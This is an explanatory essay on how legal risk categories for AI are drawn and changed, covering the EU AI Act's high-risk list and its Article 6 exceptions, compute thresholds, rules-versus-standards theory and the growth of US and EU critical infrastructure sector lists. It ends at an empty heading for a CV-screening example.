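# How risk categories in AI regulation are drawn, amended and narrowed

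## What a risk category does in a law

Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) impose their heavier duties, such as testing, record-keeping or reporting to a regulator, on only some AI systems, models, companies or economic sectors. A class singled out for these extra duties is a risk category, and the fact that puts a particular system or firm in the category is its trigger. For a program that ranks job applicants, the trigger in European Union law is what employers use the program for. For a very large language model, it is the amount of computation used to train it.

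Most of the statute does not apply to a firm whose product falls outside every risk category. A few words in a definition, or the exponent in a numerical threshold, can therefore matter more to that firm than the obligations that follow.

### Why legislators sort before they regulate

Complying with a legal duty costs money, and the cost is not much lower for a small firm or a harmless product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls regulation proportionate when the obligations match the risk and the firms that carry them have the resources to comply. Older laws often achieve this through exemptions. In the United States, for example, a business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue can be exempt from record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act.

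Regulators also have few staff, and a risk category helps them decide what to inspect first. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, a public guide to the EU law, describes most AI systems as posing limited or no risk. An agency that inspected all systems equally would spend most of its time on these. The US Federal Reserve similarly gives extra scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

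The harder problem is that people can rarely observe the harm in advance, and sometimes not afterwards either. The Commission gives the example of hiring, where it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached its result, and so hard to tell whether an applicant was unfairly disadvantaged. Bommasani and colleagues point out that evidence also becomes available at different times. A developer can estimate a model's training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes) before training begins, but can get test results only once the model exists, and can observe effects on the public only after release. A duty about how to handle training data is not much use if the developer learns only after release that it applied.

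Legislators write the law around a criterion they can count or find in a product's description, hoping that it goes along with danger. It helps if outsiders can check the criterion. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning, since a rule may achieve little if each company decides for itself whether the rule covers it.

### The EU act and the American patchwork

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices outright, including social scoring. High-risk AI systems are the next level down. Firms may sell them, but they must meet the Act's strictest duties. A system can become high-risk through Annex I, a list of product safety laws, or Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. General-purpose AI models have their own top tier, "general-purpose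 AI models with systemic risk". The EU first amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The United States has no single counterpart. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a compute threshold for AI models, but a later administration rescinded the order. Federal measures since then have included export controls on individual models.

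Much of the remaining law comes from the states. By mid-2025, Colorado had enacted a duty of care for companies that develop or deploy AI systems, aimed at harmful algorithmic decisions. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for expensive models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. How long state laws will stand is in dispute. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, June 2026) reported a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives to override them for three years. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move of this kind since December 2025, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections, though the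 elections could still lead to a federal standard.

### The kinds of trigger

A listed use can trigger a risk category. Software that sorts CVs for recruiters is on the EU's high-risk list because of the task it performs, which both a crude keyword filter and a state-of-the-art model can do.

A law that lists sectors classifies AI by where it is used. The EU list includes AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, and the Commission gives transport as one example. Critical infrastructure means services and facilities whose failure a government judges would seriously harm security, the economy or public health. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The same image-recognition model could therefore be a safety component on a railway but not in a photo album.

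Officials apply a numerical threshold by comparing a quantity with a fixed value. The EU Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit of training compute, while Biden's order used 10^26. A threshold can also be financial. SB 1047 would have set one at $100 million of a developer's spending on training.

A capability test classifies a model by what it can do. Annex XIII of the EU Act lets the Commission consider benchmark results and other evaluations when deciding which models belong in the top tier, and a scientific panel can alert it to a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues compare this kind of trigger to the laboratory tests used to enforce a limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products. Chemists agree on how to measure lead, but the report leaves open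 which evaluations of AI risk are trustworthy enough to be the basis for a legal duty.

Duties under labour law often depend on company size. US workplace safety rules, for example, partially exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. An AI law can use headcount or revenue in the same way, usually to spare firms that lack the staff to comply.

Governments can also restrict a named model or firm instead of setting general criteria. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national. The order applied to people inside and outside the country, and Chen (2026) noted in *Anthropic is complying with a government order to pull its top AI* that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic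 says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Because the trigger is only a stand-in for danger, it will sometimes misclassify cases. A category is over-inclusive when it catches cases without the risk it is meant to address, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that have that risk. The standard illustration, discussed in Diver (1983), *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, is the US rule that barred people from piloting commercial airliners once they turned sixty. The regulator was concerned about accidents and used age as a proxy for the risk of them. The pilots in the table are invented.

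| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the category** (60 or older) | Correct: a pilot of 63 with failing eyesight has to stop flying | Over-inclusion: a healthy, experienced pilot of 63 has to stop as well |
| **Outside the category** (under 60) | Under-inclusion: a pilot of 52 with an undetected heart condition keeps flying | Correct: a healthy pilot of 52 keeps flying |

A category can cover harmless cases and miss dangerous ones at the same time, and most probably do both. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If the regulator raised pilots' mandatory retirement age to 65, more healthy pilots would keep their jobs, but so would more unhealthy ones. Similarly, a higher compute threshold would exempt more of the harmless models but also more of the dangerous ones. To reduce both errors, drafters need a trigger that tracks the danger more closely,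 and such triggers tend to be harder to measure.

Which error matters more depends on the harm. Diver's extreme example is the death penalty, where the US Supreme Court considered a wrongful execution so grave that it distrusted rigid statutes altogether. For AI, it is less clear which error matters more, because people disagree about how bad the missed cases could be.

### Why precise rules misfire and vague standards cost more

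Instead of using a category as a stand-in for danger, a law could simply forbid unreasonably dangerous AI. Legal scholars have examined that option in other fields. Diver, for example, compares three versions of a retirement rule for pilots. The first sets an age limit of sixty. The second bars any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses tables that combine age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other measures, and disqualifies pilots with particular combinations.

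Diver judges each version on three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a well-defined meaning that everyone shares, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if its results match the policy behind it. The age limit is perfectly transparent, but it grounds many pilots who should be flying. The "unreasonable risk" version seems to match the policy, but two examiners may interpret it differently. The tables might separate safe pilots from unsafe ones quite well, but they are tedious to use.

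Adding an exception to the simple version does not solve the drafter's problem. If the regulator exempts especially fit pilots over sixty, someone must define "fit". "Reasonably healthy" is vague again. A test of lifting 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes is precise but has little to do with flying, and a more careful test would end up as complex as the tables.

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that officials treat as a reason to act even in cases where it gives the wrong answer. Lawmakers who set the driving age at sixteen know that age is an imperfect measure of responsibility. If the police could waive the age whenever a fifteen-year-old seemed sensible, sixteen would be only a rule of thumb. Schauer adds that even a rule that appears to fit every case can give the wrong answer in circumstances that its drafters did not imagine.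 He also distinguishes rules from commands by their generality. On his account, the June order against two named models is a command because it did not generalise to other models, though it could still be mistaken about those two.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) finds that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more for people to interpret before they act and for courts or agencies to apply afterwards. People are also more likely to behave as a law intends when they can find out what it requires at little cost. A software company can calculate whether it meets a compute threshold, but under a ban on "unreasonable risk" it has to pay lawyers to guess what the ban covers.

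Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether officials settle its content before or after people act. Diver's medical tables are elaborate, but they are still a rule because their content is settled in advance. Drafters of AI laws who dislike a crude threshold can therefore write a more complicated rule instead of a vague standard.

Precise rules are not always better than vague standards. Officials sometimes misread vague standards, but Diver argues that precision replaces those errors with drafting mistakes. Simple rules are not always cheap to run, either. The age limit, for example, brings petitions for exemption, and handling them can use up much of the saving. Diver favours precision where an agency handles many cases or where offenders can easily hide what they do. Of four US agencies whose penalties he had studied, the mine safety regulator had the most cases and the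 most transparent penalty standard. He expects policymakers to prefer something more flexible or more complex where a wrong classification does great damage.

Lists and numbers suit AI regulation because there are many products and few inspectors, but fast technical change makes any list or number likely to produce wrong results sooner. Politics also affects the choice. Diver expects legislatures and other large bodies to drift towards vague wording, since members who disagree about where the line belongs can still agree on "unreasonable".

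### Four ways a category's reach can change

A category's reach is the set of systems, models or firms that its duties actually apply to at a given time. Its reach can change in four ways, only one of which requires rewriting the category.

The most visible way to change a risk category is to amend the law's text. The Digital Omnibus moved the EU's machinery regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The stated reason, quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, was that applying the regulation together with the AI Act "might lead to overlaps". The Omnibus also widened the Act by banning AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Anyone can follow such changes. The European Parliament adopted its position in a public resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*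 (2026), and a law firm's copy of the Act, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), marks deletions in red and additions in green.

Reinterpretation can change a category without changing its wording. The European Commission has published guidelines on what counts as an "AI system" to help firms work out whether the Act applies to them. If it revised them, the Act might apply to different firms without any vote in Parliament. Schauer offers a reason to expect reinterpretation to narrow categories more often than it widens them. A restaurant owner who admits a guide dog despite a "No dogs allowed" sign seems to take less liberty with the rule than one who uses the sign to turn away bears and pigs. He warns that this intuition rests on a particular view of which official mistakes are worse, so it suggests a tendency at most.

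Changing the start date delays a category's duties without changing what the category covers. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III uses and by 12 months for Annex I products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendment. CV-sorting software, for example, stays on the high-risk list, but its maker has 16 more months before the duties apply.

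The models or firms a category covers can also change without any amendment to the law. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability, so a model below a fixed compute threshold may come to match an earlier one above it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds may need very frequent updates. Similarly, inflation alone can carry a firm over an unchanged revenue threshold. Legislators may not notice such changes for some time. Diver observes that amending rules in general is costly, and the losses from a poorly fitting rule continue until it is amended. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to provide procedures from the start for changing a threshold's value and for replacing the metric it uses.

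## How critical infrastructure lists grew, and how AI laws borrow them

The US list of critical infrastructure is old enough to show how a list of sectors holds up over decades, while AI laws are still too recent. In a review that Congress ordered, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2021) counted at least twelve changes to the list since 1996. The EU keeps comparable lists, and AI rules in the US and the EU have reused these lists.

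### From twelve sectors to sixteen

American officials who discussed infrastructure in the 1980s were mostly concerned with whether the country had enough public works, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure and Key Assets*. The term took on its present meaning in response to terrorism. President Clinton set up a commission on threats to infrastructure in 1996, after the Oklahoma City bombing, and in May 1998 he signed *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (PDD-63), which defines critical infrastructures as systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government". The directive gives six examples, but the words "not limited to" leave the list open. DHS counts twelve sectors under it. Clinton wanted companies to take part voluntarily and reserved regulation for "a material failure of the market", so being on the list placed little burden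 on a company.

In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition is still in force, and the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) quotes it in full. In Kaplow's terms it is a standard, because Congress named no sectors and left officials to work out what "vital" means.

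The George W. Bush administration soon lengthened the list, to 14 sectors in its 2002 homeland security strategy and 18 by the end of 2003. The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-7* (December 2003) also protects "key resources", including targets whose destruction could affect "our national prestige and morale", which brought national monuments onto the list. HSPD-7 instructs DHS to evaluate the need for "additional" categories over time, but does not tell it to look for categories to drop.

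DHS first used this power in 2008 to add critical manufacturing, which includes makers of metals, machinery and electrical equipment. No attack seems to have prompted the change. Executive orders from 2001 had mentioned manufacturing, but HSPD-7 left it out.

By 2013 the government's concerns had widened beyond terrorism to include disasters such as the failure of the New Orleans levees during Hurricane Katrina. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21), issued that year, covered all types of hazards. It also reduced the number of sectors to 16 by making national monuments a subsector of government facilities and postal services a subsector of transportation.

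The most contested addition came on 6 January 2017, when Jeh Johnson, the outgoing Secretary of Homeland Security, made election infrastructure another subsector of government facilities. US intelligence agencies published their findings on Russian interference in the 2016 election the same day. The new subsector included polling places, vote-counting sites, voter registration databases and voting machines.

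States run American elections, and many of their officials had opposed the designation since the secretary first raised it in August 2016. They feared that federal help would turn into federal supervision. Georgia's Secretary of State, Brian Kemp, called the designation overreach, and in February 2017 the National Association of Secretaries of State passed a resolution against it. The secretary answered that designation brought no federal regulation and only gave states priority for help they asked for. The Trump administration kept the subsector. In September 2026 DHS was still offering election offices free, voluntary services, such as scans for software vulnerabilities.

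| Year | Decision | Sectors | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | PDD-63 | 12 | Lead agencies for each sector |
| 2002 | National Strategy for Homeland Security | 14 | Food, agriculture, chemicals, defence industry, post and monuments join |
| 2003 | HSPD-7 | 18 | Dams, nuclear sites and commercial facilities now on the list |
| 2006 | National Infrastructure Protection Plan | 17 | Regrouping |
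| 2008 | DHS designation | 18 | Critical manufacturing joins |
| 2013 | PPD-21 | 16 | Monuments and post become subsectors |
| 2017 | DHS designation | 16 | Elections join as a subsector |
| 2024 | National Security Memorandum 22 | 16 | No change |

### Space and data centres

The 2021 DHS review named two candidates for new sectors, space and the "bioeconomy" (industries based on biotechnology), and raised the possibility of merging existing ones (Nextgov, *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, 2022). Emergency services, for example, overlap with government facilities, and the United States already had more sectors than the average country in a 2018 OECD survey. The review also found that the government had no settled procedure or criteria for changing the list, and that no law defined "sector".

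President Biden's National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), of April 2024, replaced PPD-21 but kept its 16 sectors. Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024) mentions the omission of space at the top of its report. According to CyberScoop, cybersecurity specialists had hoped the memorandum would add space or cloud computing as a sector, and officials said the National Security Council had considered the change but decided against it. The Cipher Brief's *The Biden Administration Left Space Vulnerable to Cyberattack*, an opinion article, counts at least three times when the administration could have designated space but did not.

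Supporters have since turned to Congress. A House bill, H.R. 1154, would require DHS to create a space sector, and the unofficial tracker congress.wiki lists it as referred to committee. In late November, *Space Critical Infrastructure* (Overell and Fixler, 2026) was still addressing Congress on protecting space systems.

In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a critical infrastructure sector for AI that would include data centres, specialised chips, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the companies that develop frontier models. Johnson (2026) reported the proposal in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* and noted that there were still 16 sectors. Iranian drones had attacked Amazon-owned data centres within the previous year. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that frontier models would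 eventually count as critical infrastructure, but perhaps through an existing sector such as information technology. He also predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead.

The Trump administration has kept the list the same but changed what being on it means. In March 2025, DHS ended the arrangement that had let companies and agencies talk confidentially since 2006, and President Trump called on the states to take more responsibility for preparedness. *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reports that infrastructure operators objected and that DHS proposed a replacement in July 2026.

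### Short lists inside the long one

A sector is too large a unit to protect. In 2003 DHS had a database of 160 key assets. It then asked the states for nominations, and by 2006 the database held 77,069 assets, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco had entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City had listed subway stations individually. The database clearly included too many assets, and the Congressional Research Service recounts that the department's inspector general could not be sure it included the truly critical ones.

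In 2007 Congress required a separate, classified list of priorities. DHS came to judge nominations by four consequences: deaths, economic loss, the length of mass evacuations and damage to national security. By May 2021 this list had 1,404 assets, with 88 in the top level. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinates this work, told congressional auditors the results were of little use. Some states had declined to take part because of the cost or because they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a system failed.

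Another short list dates from 2013, when President Obama issued an executive order on cybersecurity. Under Section 9 of the order, DHS identifies each year the infrastructure where a cyber incident could "reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects". Officials call the organisations concerned "Section 9 entities". CISA's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk (“Section 9 Report”) Summary* describes a later order by President Trump that had DHS work out which federal powers could support these entities.

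NSM-22 created a similar category, "systemically important entities", for organisations that control infrastructure whose disruption would cause nationally significant and cascading harm. The memorandum left federal agencies to decide how to choose them. The government does not publish the list, according to a law firm's alert, *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation*, so outsiders cannot check which companies it misses.

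CISA made another selection in 2026. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said in November that the agency had picked about 100 companies for talks on hardening their systems. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) describes the method. An interagency group identified the companies with the most important functions, and CISA compared these with five to six years of intelligence on what attackers seemed to value. CISA gave priority to companies that appeared in both. Andersen added that talks with a port operator would also have to involve the port's energy and telecommunications providers, so the talks could extend beyond the original 100 companies.

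When a list carries legal duties, it needs to be shortened more publicly. In 2022 Congress told CISA to require certain critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents. Under the rule CISA proposed in 2024, companies would determine their own sector. The rule would cover companies above a size threshold, measured by staff or revenue, and some smaller ones that meet sector-specific criteria. CISA estimated that this would still include about 316,000 entities.

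### The EU goes from seven sectors to eighteen

The EU's first directive on network and information security, the NIS Directive of 2016, covered seven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. It also put lighter duties on online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. Each member state decided which operators in the seven sectors were essential, and the European Commission found in 2019 that one country had identified 20 and another more than 10,000.

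The second directive, NIS2, dates from December 2022 and covers 18 sectors. Eleven are "sectors of high criticality". These are the original seven plus waste water, public administration, space and the management of IT services for other businesses. The remaining seven are postal services, waste management, chemicals, food, manufacturing, digital providers and research. The European list thus covers space and data centres, neither of which has its own US sector yet.

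NIS2 also replaced most of the selection by member states with a size rule. In general, the directive covers a company in a listed sector if it is at least medium-sized by the EU's definition, which means that it has at least 50 employees or that its annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. The directive covers some providers at any size, such as those that run top-level internet domains, because a large part of the internet can depend on a very small organisation.

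The size rule would cover a hypothetical water supplier with 60 employees that serves 20,000 people. Unless an exception applied, it would miss one with 30 employees, a turnover of €8 million and a largely automated network that serves 100,000. The rule's main attraction is that national authorities no longer have to make thousands of individual decisions, but headcount is a rough proxy for how many people would lose their water if a supplier failed.

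The directive covers well over 100,000 entities. In January 2026, the Commission proposed exempting some very small firms and lightening the rules for companies just above medium size, but it did not propose removing any whole sector.

### Why sectors join and rarely leave

By DHS's count, the federal government has added four sectors since 2002 and removed two. The two it removed, monuments and postal services, stayed on the list as subsectors. The number of sectors has fallen since 2003 even though the government has not dropped any industry, so it is a poor measure of how much the list covers.

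One explanation for the imbalance is that designation brings support. Johnson lists incident response, cybersecurity software and tailored threat intelligence, often free. Designation can also bring unplanned benefits. In March 2020 CISA published advisory guidelines on critical workers, which some states wrote into their pandemic closure rules and business leaders cited as grounds for keeping workplaces open.

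Support alone does not explain which sectors are on the list. The space industry asked to join, and a source told CyberScoop that it was "really harping on" the subject. In 2023 CSC 2.0, the successor to a cybersecurity commission that Congress had created, proposed a space sector led by NASA and asked for substantial funding, because "policy without resources is merely rhetoric". Space is still not on the list, while elections are, even though many of the state officials who were supposed to benefit had objected.

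The other explanation is that crises lead to additions and nothing forces removals. The claim about additions fits the Oklahoma City bombing, September 11 and the Russian interference of 2016. But critical manufacturing was added without a crisis, and some crises did not lead to a new sector. A pandemic did not lead to the addition of the bioeconomy, and the Russian cyberattack on the Viasat satellite network in 2022 did not lead to the addition of space.

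The second half of the claim holds up better. If a sector goes ten years without a serious attack, officials cannot easily tell whether it was never critical or whether the protection worked. An official who removes it takes the blame for any later attack, while the burden of keeping it is spread thinly over everyone. Short lists also reduce some of the pressure to remove entries, because an agency can ignore minor ones, such as petting zoos, without deleting them. Since 2021 the law has required DHS to review the sectors at least every five years. The 2021 review raised mergers as well as additions, but NSM-22 made neither. That is only one cycle, but a duty to review does not seem enough to get entries removed.

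NIS2, by comparison, gives companies far more duties than benefits. Fines for the most important entities can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Free services can hardly explain why its list grew from seven sectors to eighteen, though they may explain why American companies seldom complain about being listed. In Europe, where listing is expensive, there is pressure to narrow the law. So far the Commission has given smaller firms relief but left the sectors in place.

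### What AI laws borrow

Governments often reuse infrastructure definitions for purposes their drafters did not have in mind. US judges, for instance, apply a version of the 2001 definition when they sentence hackers. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI reused the sector list, requiring each sector's lead agency to assess the risks of AI there and report to DHS every year from 2024. GAO, Congress's auditing office, examined the resulting assessments for all 16 sectors and one subsector. An industry without a sector, such as space, did not have its own lead agency to write an assessment.

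The EU AI Act borrows much less. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as "safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic", or in "the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity". A system falls under this point only if it is intended for one of the named kinds of infrastructure and serves as a safety component there.

The first filter leaves out most of the NIS2 sectors. Point 2 omits waste water, space, food and banking, as well as oil, which NIS2 includes under energy. The AI Act covers some of the missing uses elsewhere, such as through the product laws in Annex I or the separate entry for credit scoring.

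The Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) link "critical digital infrastructure" to a list in the annex of the 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities. The list includes data centres, cloud services and internet exchange points. If EU legislators changed that list, the reach of point 2 could change without an amendment to the AI Act.

The second filter excludes most AI in the infrastructure that remains. Suppose a regional grid operator uses two AI systems. One forecasts electricity demand. If it predicts 4,000 megawatts for 6 p.m. and demand reaches 4,400, the operator has to buy the difference at a high price. The other monitors a power line and opens a circuit breaker to cut the current when a tree falls on the line. If it fails to act, the line may start a fire or electrocute someone.

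The breaker system is a safety component because its purpose is to protect people and property, while the forecasting system ordinarily is not. Both are used in the supply of electricity, and a US agency would place both in the energy sector, but only the breaker system is high-risk under point 2.

The line between them is less clear than the example suggests. The Act as adopted in 2024 also counted a component as a safety component if its failure endangers health, safety or property, a definition that the Digital Omnibus has since changed. On a freezing evening with no spare generation, a forecast that is far too low could contribute to a deadly blackout. The recitals point to a narrower reading, which would exclude the forecast. They describe safety components as systems that "directly protect" infrastructure or people and that are "not necessary in order for the system to function".

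The same passage makes some breaker systems harder to classify. An AI system that opens and closes breakers all day to route power is part of how the grid functions, which counts against treating it as a safety component. But it could kill a repair crew by switching a line back on while they were working on it.

The recitals also exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. An AI system that only detects hackers trying to reach the breaker is therefore outside point 2, even though NIS2 lists the electricity sector because of cyberattacks.

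## How the EU's list of high-risk AI uses was drawn up

Annex III lists high-risk AI uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, first described a high-risk category in a White Paper in February 2020 and proposed a list in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, each rewrote the list before they reached a deal in December 2023.

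### From risky sectors to listed uses

Under the White Paper's test, an AI application would be high-risk only if it was used in a sector on an exhaustive list and in a way likely to create significant risks. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal blog's summary, the Commission mentioned healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as likely sectors. A hospital's diagnostic software would probably have met both conditions. The Commission used a hospital's appointment scheduler as an example of what it wanted to leave out, since it would have met only the sector condition.

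Hiring did not fit a test based on sector, because every sector hires people, and a biased hiring program can do as much damage at a supermarket chain as at a hospital. The Commission therefore proposed to treat recruitment as high-risk in every sector, as the think tank cep's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* notes. This was a large exception to a list of sectors that the Commission had not yet settled.

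The Commission's April 2021 proposal dropped the sector test and instead listed particular uses, grouped into areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Any AI system intended for a listed use was high-risk, with no assessment of how much risk that particular system posed. This made the category simple to apply, but it also covered trivial tools. A program that only sorted job applications by language arguably fell under the same entry as one that rejected applicants.

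### What the Council and Parliament changed

The Council adopted its version on 6 December 2022, and Parliament voted for its own on 14 June 2023. Negotiators from both institutions and the Commission then met in trilogues. Before the October session, the Council's presidency circulated a working note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), with the three versions side by side. The table takes those versions from the note and the final text from *Annex III*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the adopted list. Parliament and the Council formally adopted the December 2023 deal the following spring, so the last column covers both the deal and the adopted text. A dash means that a version did not list the use.

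| Use of AI | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | December 2023 deal and 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety components of critical digital infrastructure | – | Added | Added | Listed |
| Life and health insurance | – | Added risk assessment and pricing, except by small firms for their own use | Added decisions on who is eligible | Risk assessment and pricing, small firms included |
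| Credit scoring | Listed, except small providers' own use | Kept, with a similar exception | Kept, except for fraud detection | Listed, except for fraud detection |
| Spotting cheating in exams | – | – | Added | Listed |
| Predicting who will commit a crime | Listed | Kept | Moved to the banned practices | Banned if based only on profiling or personality traits, otherwise listed |
| Deepfake detection by police | Listed | Removed | Removed | – |
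| Crime analytics (police searches for hidden patterns in large datasets) | Listed | Removed | Kept | – |
| Checking travel documents | Listed | Removed | Kept | – |
| Forecasting migration | – | – | Added | – |
| Recommender systems of the largest social media platforms | – | – | Added | – |
| Influencing elections or voters | – | – | Added | Listed |

Parliament and the Council both wanted critical digital infrastructure on the list, so they agreed on it easily. Insurance took more bargaining. The Council had wanted to exempt small firms that built insurance or credit-scoring systems for their own use. Its presidency then suggested dropping the exemption, because the effect on people's rights "would not depend on the size of the company".

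Law enforcement uses were harder to agree on. Parliament wanted to ban systems that predict who will offend, while the Council presidency called predictive policing an important tool for the police. The final Act bans systems that make these predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, and treats the rest as high-risk.

In the Council of the European Union's October 2023 note, the presidency explained some of the proposed deletions. It argued that crime analytics affected fundamental rights less than predictive policing did. It also said that document checks only confirmed whether a passport was genuine and were improving in quality, and that the effect of forecasting migration seemed "negligible". The note presents these judgements about risk as parts of a "balanced compromise" and cites no data for them. A forecast of arrivals does not decide any individual's case, though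 a government might use one to decide where to send border guards.

Parliament secured an entry on elections, which covers systems intended to influence how people vote but not tools that only help a campaign with its logistics. Its entry on recommender systems, which choose the posts that users see, did not make the final list. The EU's Digital Services Act puts duties on the platforms that use these systems, which may have made the entry look redundant, although the Act was already in force when Parliament proposed the entry.

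### The two routes into the category

An AI system can become high-risk in two ways, one of which is through Annex III. The European Commission's official copy of *Article 6* shows both as legislators adopted them in 2024.

Article 6(1) classes an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions, both based on the product safety laws in Annex I. The system must be a product that one of those laws covers, or a safety component of such a product. The same law must also require an assessment by an authorised outside organisation, called a notified body, before the manufacturer can sell the product. Before the 2026 amendment, Annex I contained 20 laws, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. They include the laws on toys, machinery and medical devices.

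An AI component that stops a surgical robot from cutting too deep is high-risk because the robot is a medical device that needs a notified body's approval. If a manufacturer may certify a simpler medical device itself, the AI in that device does not become high-risk under Article 6(1). If legislators relaxed the assessment rules in a product law, AI in the products it covers could therefore leave the high-risk category without any change to the AI Act.

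Article 6(2) also makes the AI systems listed in Annex III high-risk, whether or not they are part of a regulated product. Classification depends on the purpose that the provider, usually the developer, states in the system's instructions, marketing and technical documents. The law firm Freshfields points out that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change what a system is for, so a company cannot avoid the category just by having a person check the output.

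### The exception, condition by condition

Both the Council and Parliament thought the Commission's list would catch too many harmless systems. The Council would have excluded a system if its output, such as a translation for information, was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament would have counted a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that saw no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to object.

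The presidency's September 2023 compromise made listed systems high-risk by default but let providers exempt themselves under any of three conditions. Parliament wanted looser conditions. The trilogue of 2 and 3 October ended without agreement, and negotiators settled the wording of Article 6 later that month, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023).

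Under the resulting Article 6(3), a system in Annex III is not high-risk if it does not pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This exception applies where the system meets any one of four conditions, but it does not apply to the product route in Article 6(1). The examples below come from the recitals in the Council of the European Union's official text of the Act, except those marked as invented.

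Condition (a) is that the system performs "a narrow procedural task", such as turning free text into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicates among many applications. The September draft had also required the task to be "of low complexity". Without that requirement, a very capable model can qualify if its task is narrow.

Condition (b) covers systems that improve the result of a completed human activity. A program that gives a finished document a more professional tone would qualify, since a person has already decided what the document should say. The condition fits less clearly where tone carries a judgement. A hypothetical program that edits a manager's appraisal, for example, could change "adequate" to "disappointing".

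Condition (c) covers systems that detect patterns in earlier decisions or departures from them. A school could use one to check whether a teacher had marked some students differently from the rest. The system must not replace or influence the completed human assessment "without proper human review", so it can flag a grade but not correct it on its own. The September draft did not include this condition.

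Condition (d) exempts a system that performs a preparatory task for an assessment. The recitals mention indexing, searching and translating documents. This is probably the hardest condition to define, because almost everything done before a decision prepares for it. Even translation can affect an assessment, since a mistranslated sentence about where an asylum applicant was tortured could make their account seem inconsistent.

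An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Many of the listed uses consist of such profiling, so the exception is mostly useful for tools that handle documents without assessing the people in them.

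A provider can use the exception without anyone's approval, but Article 6(4) requires it to document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market, register the system in an EU database and show the documents to national authorities if they ask.

### A CV-screening tool, step by step

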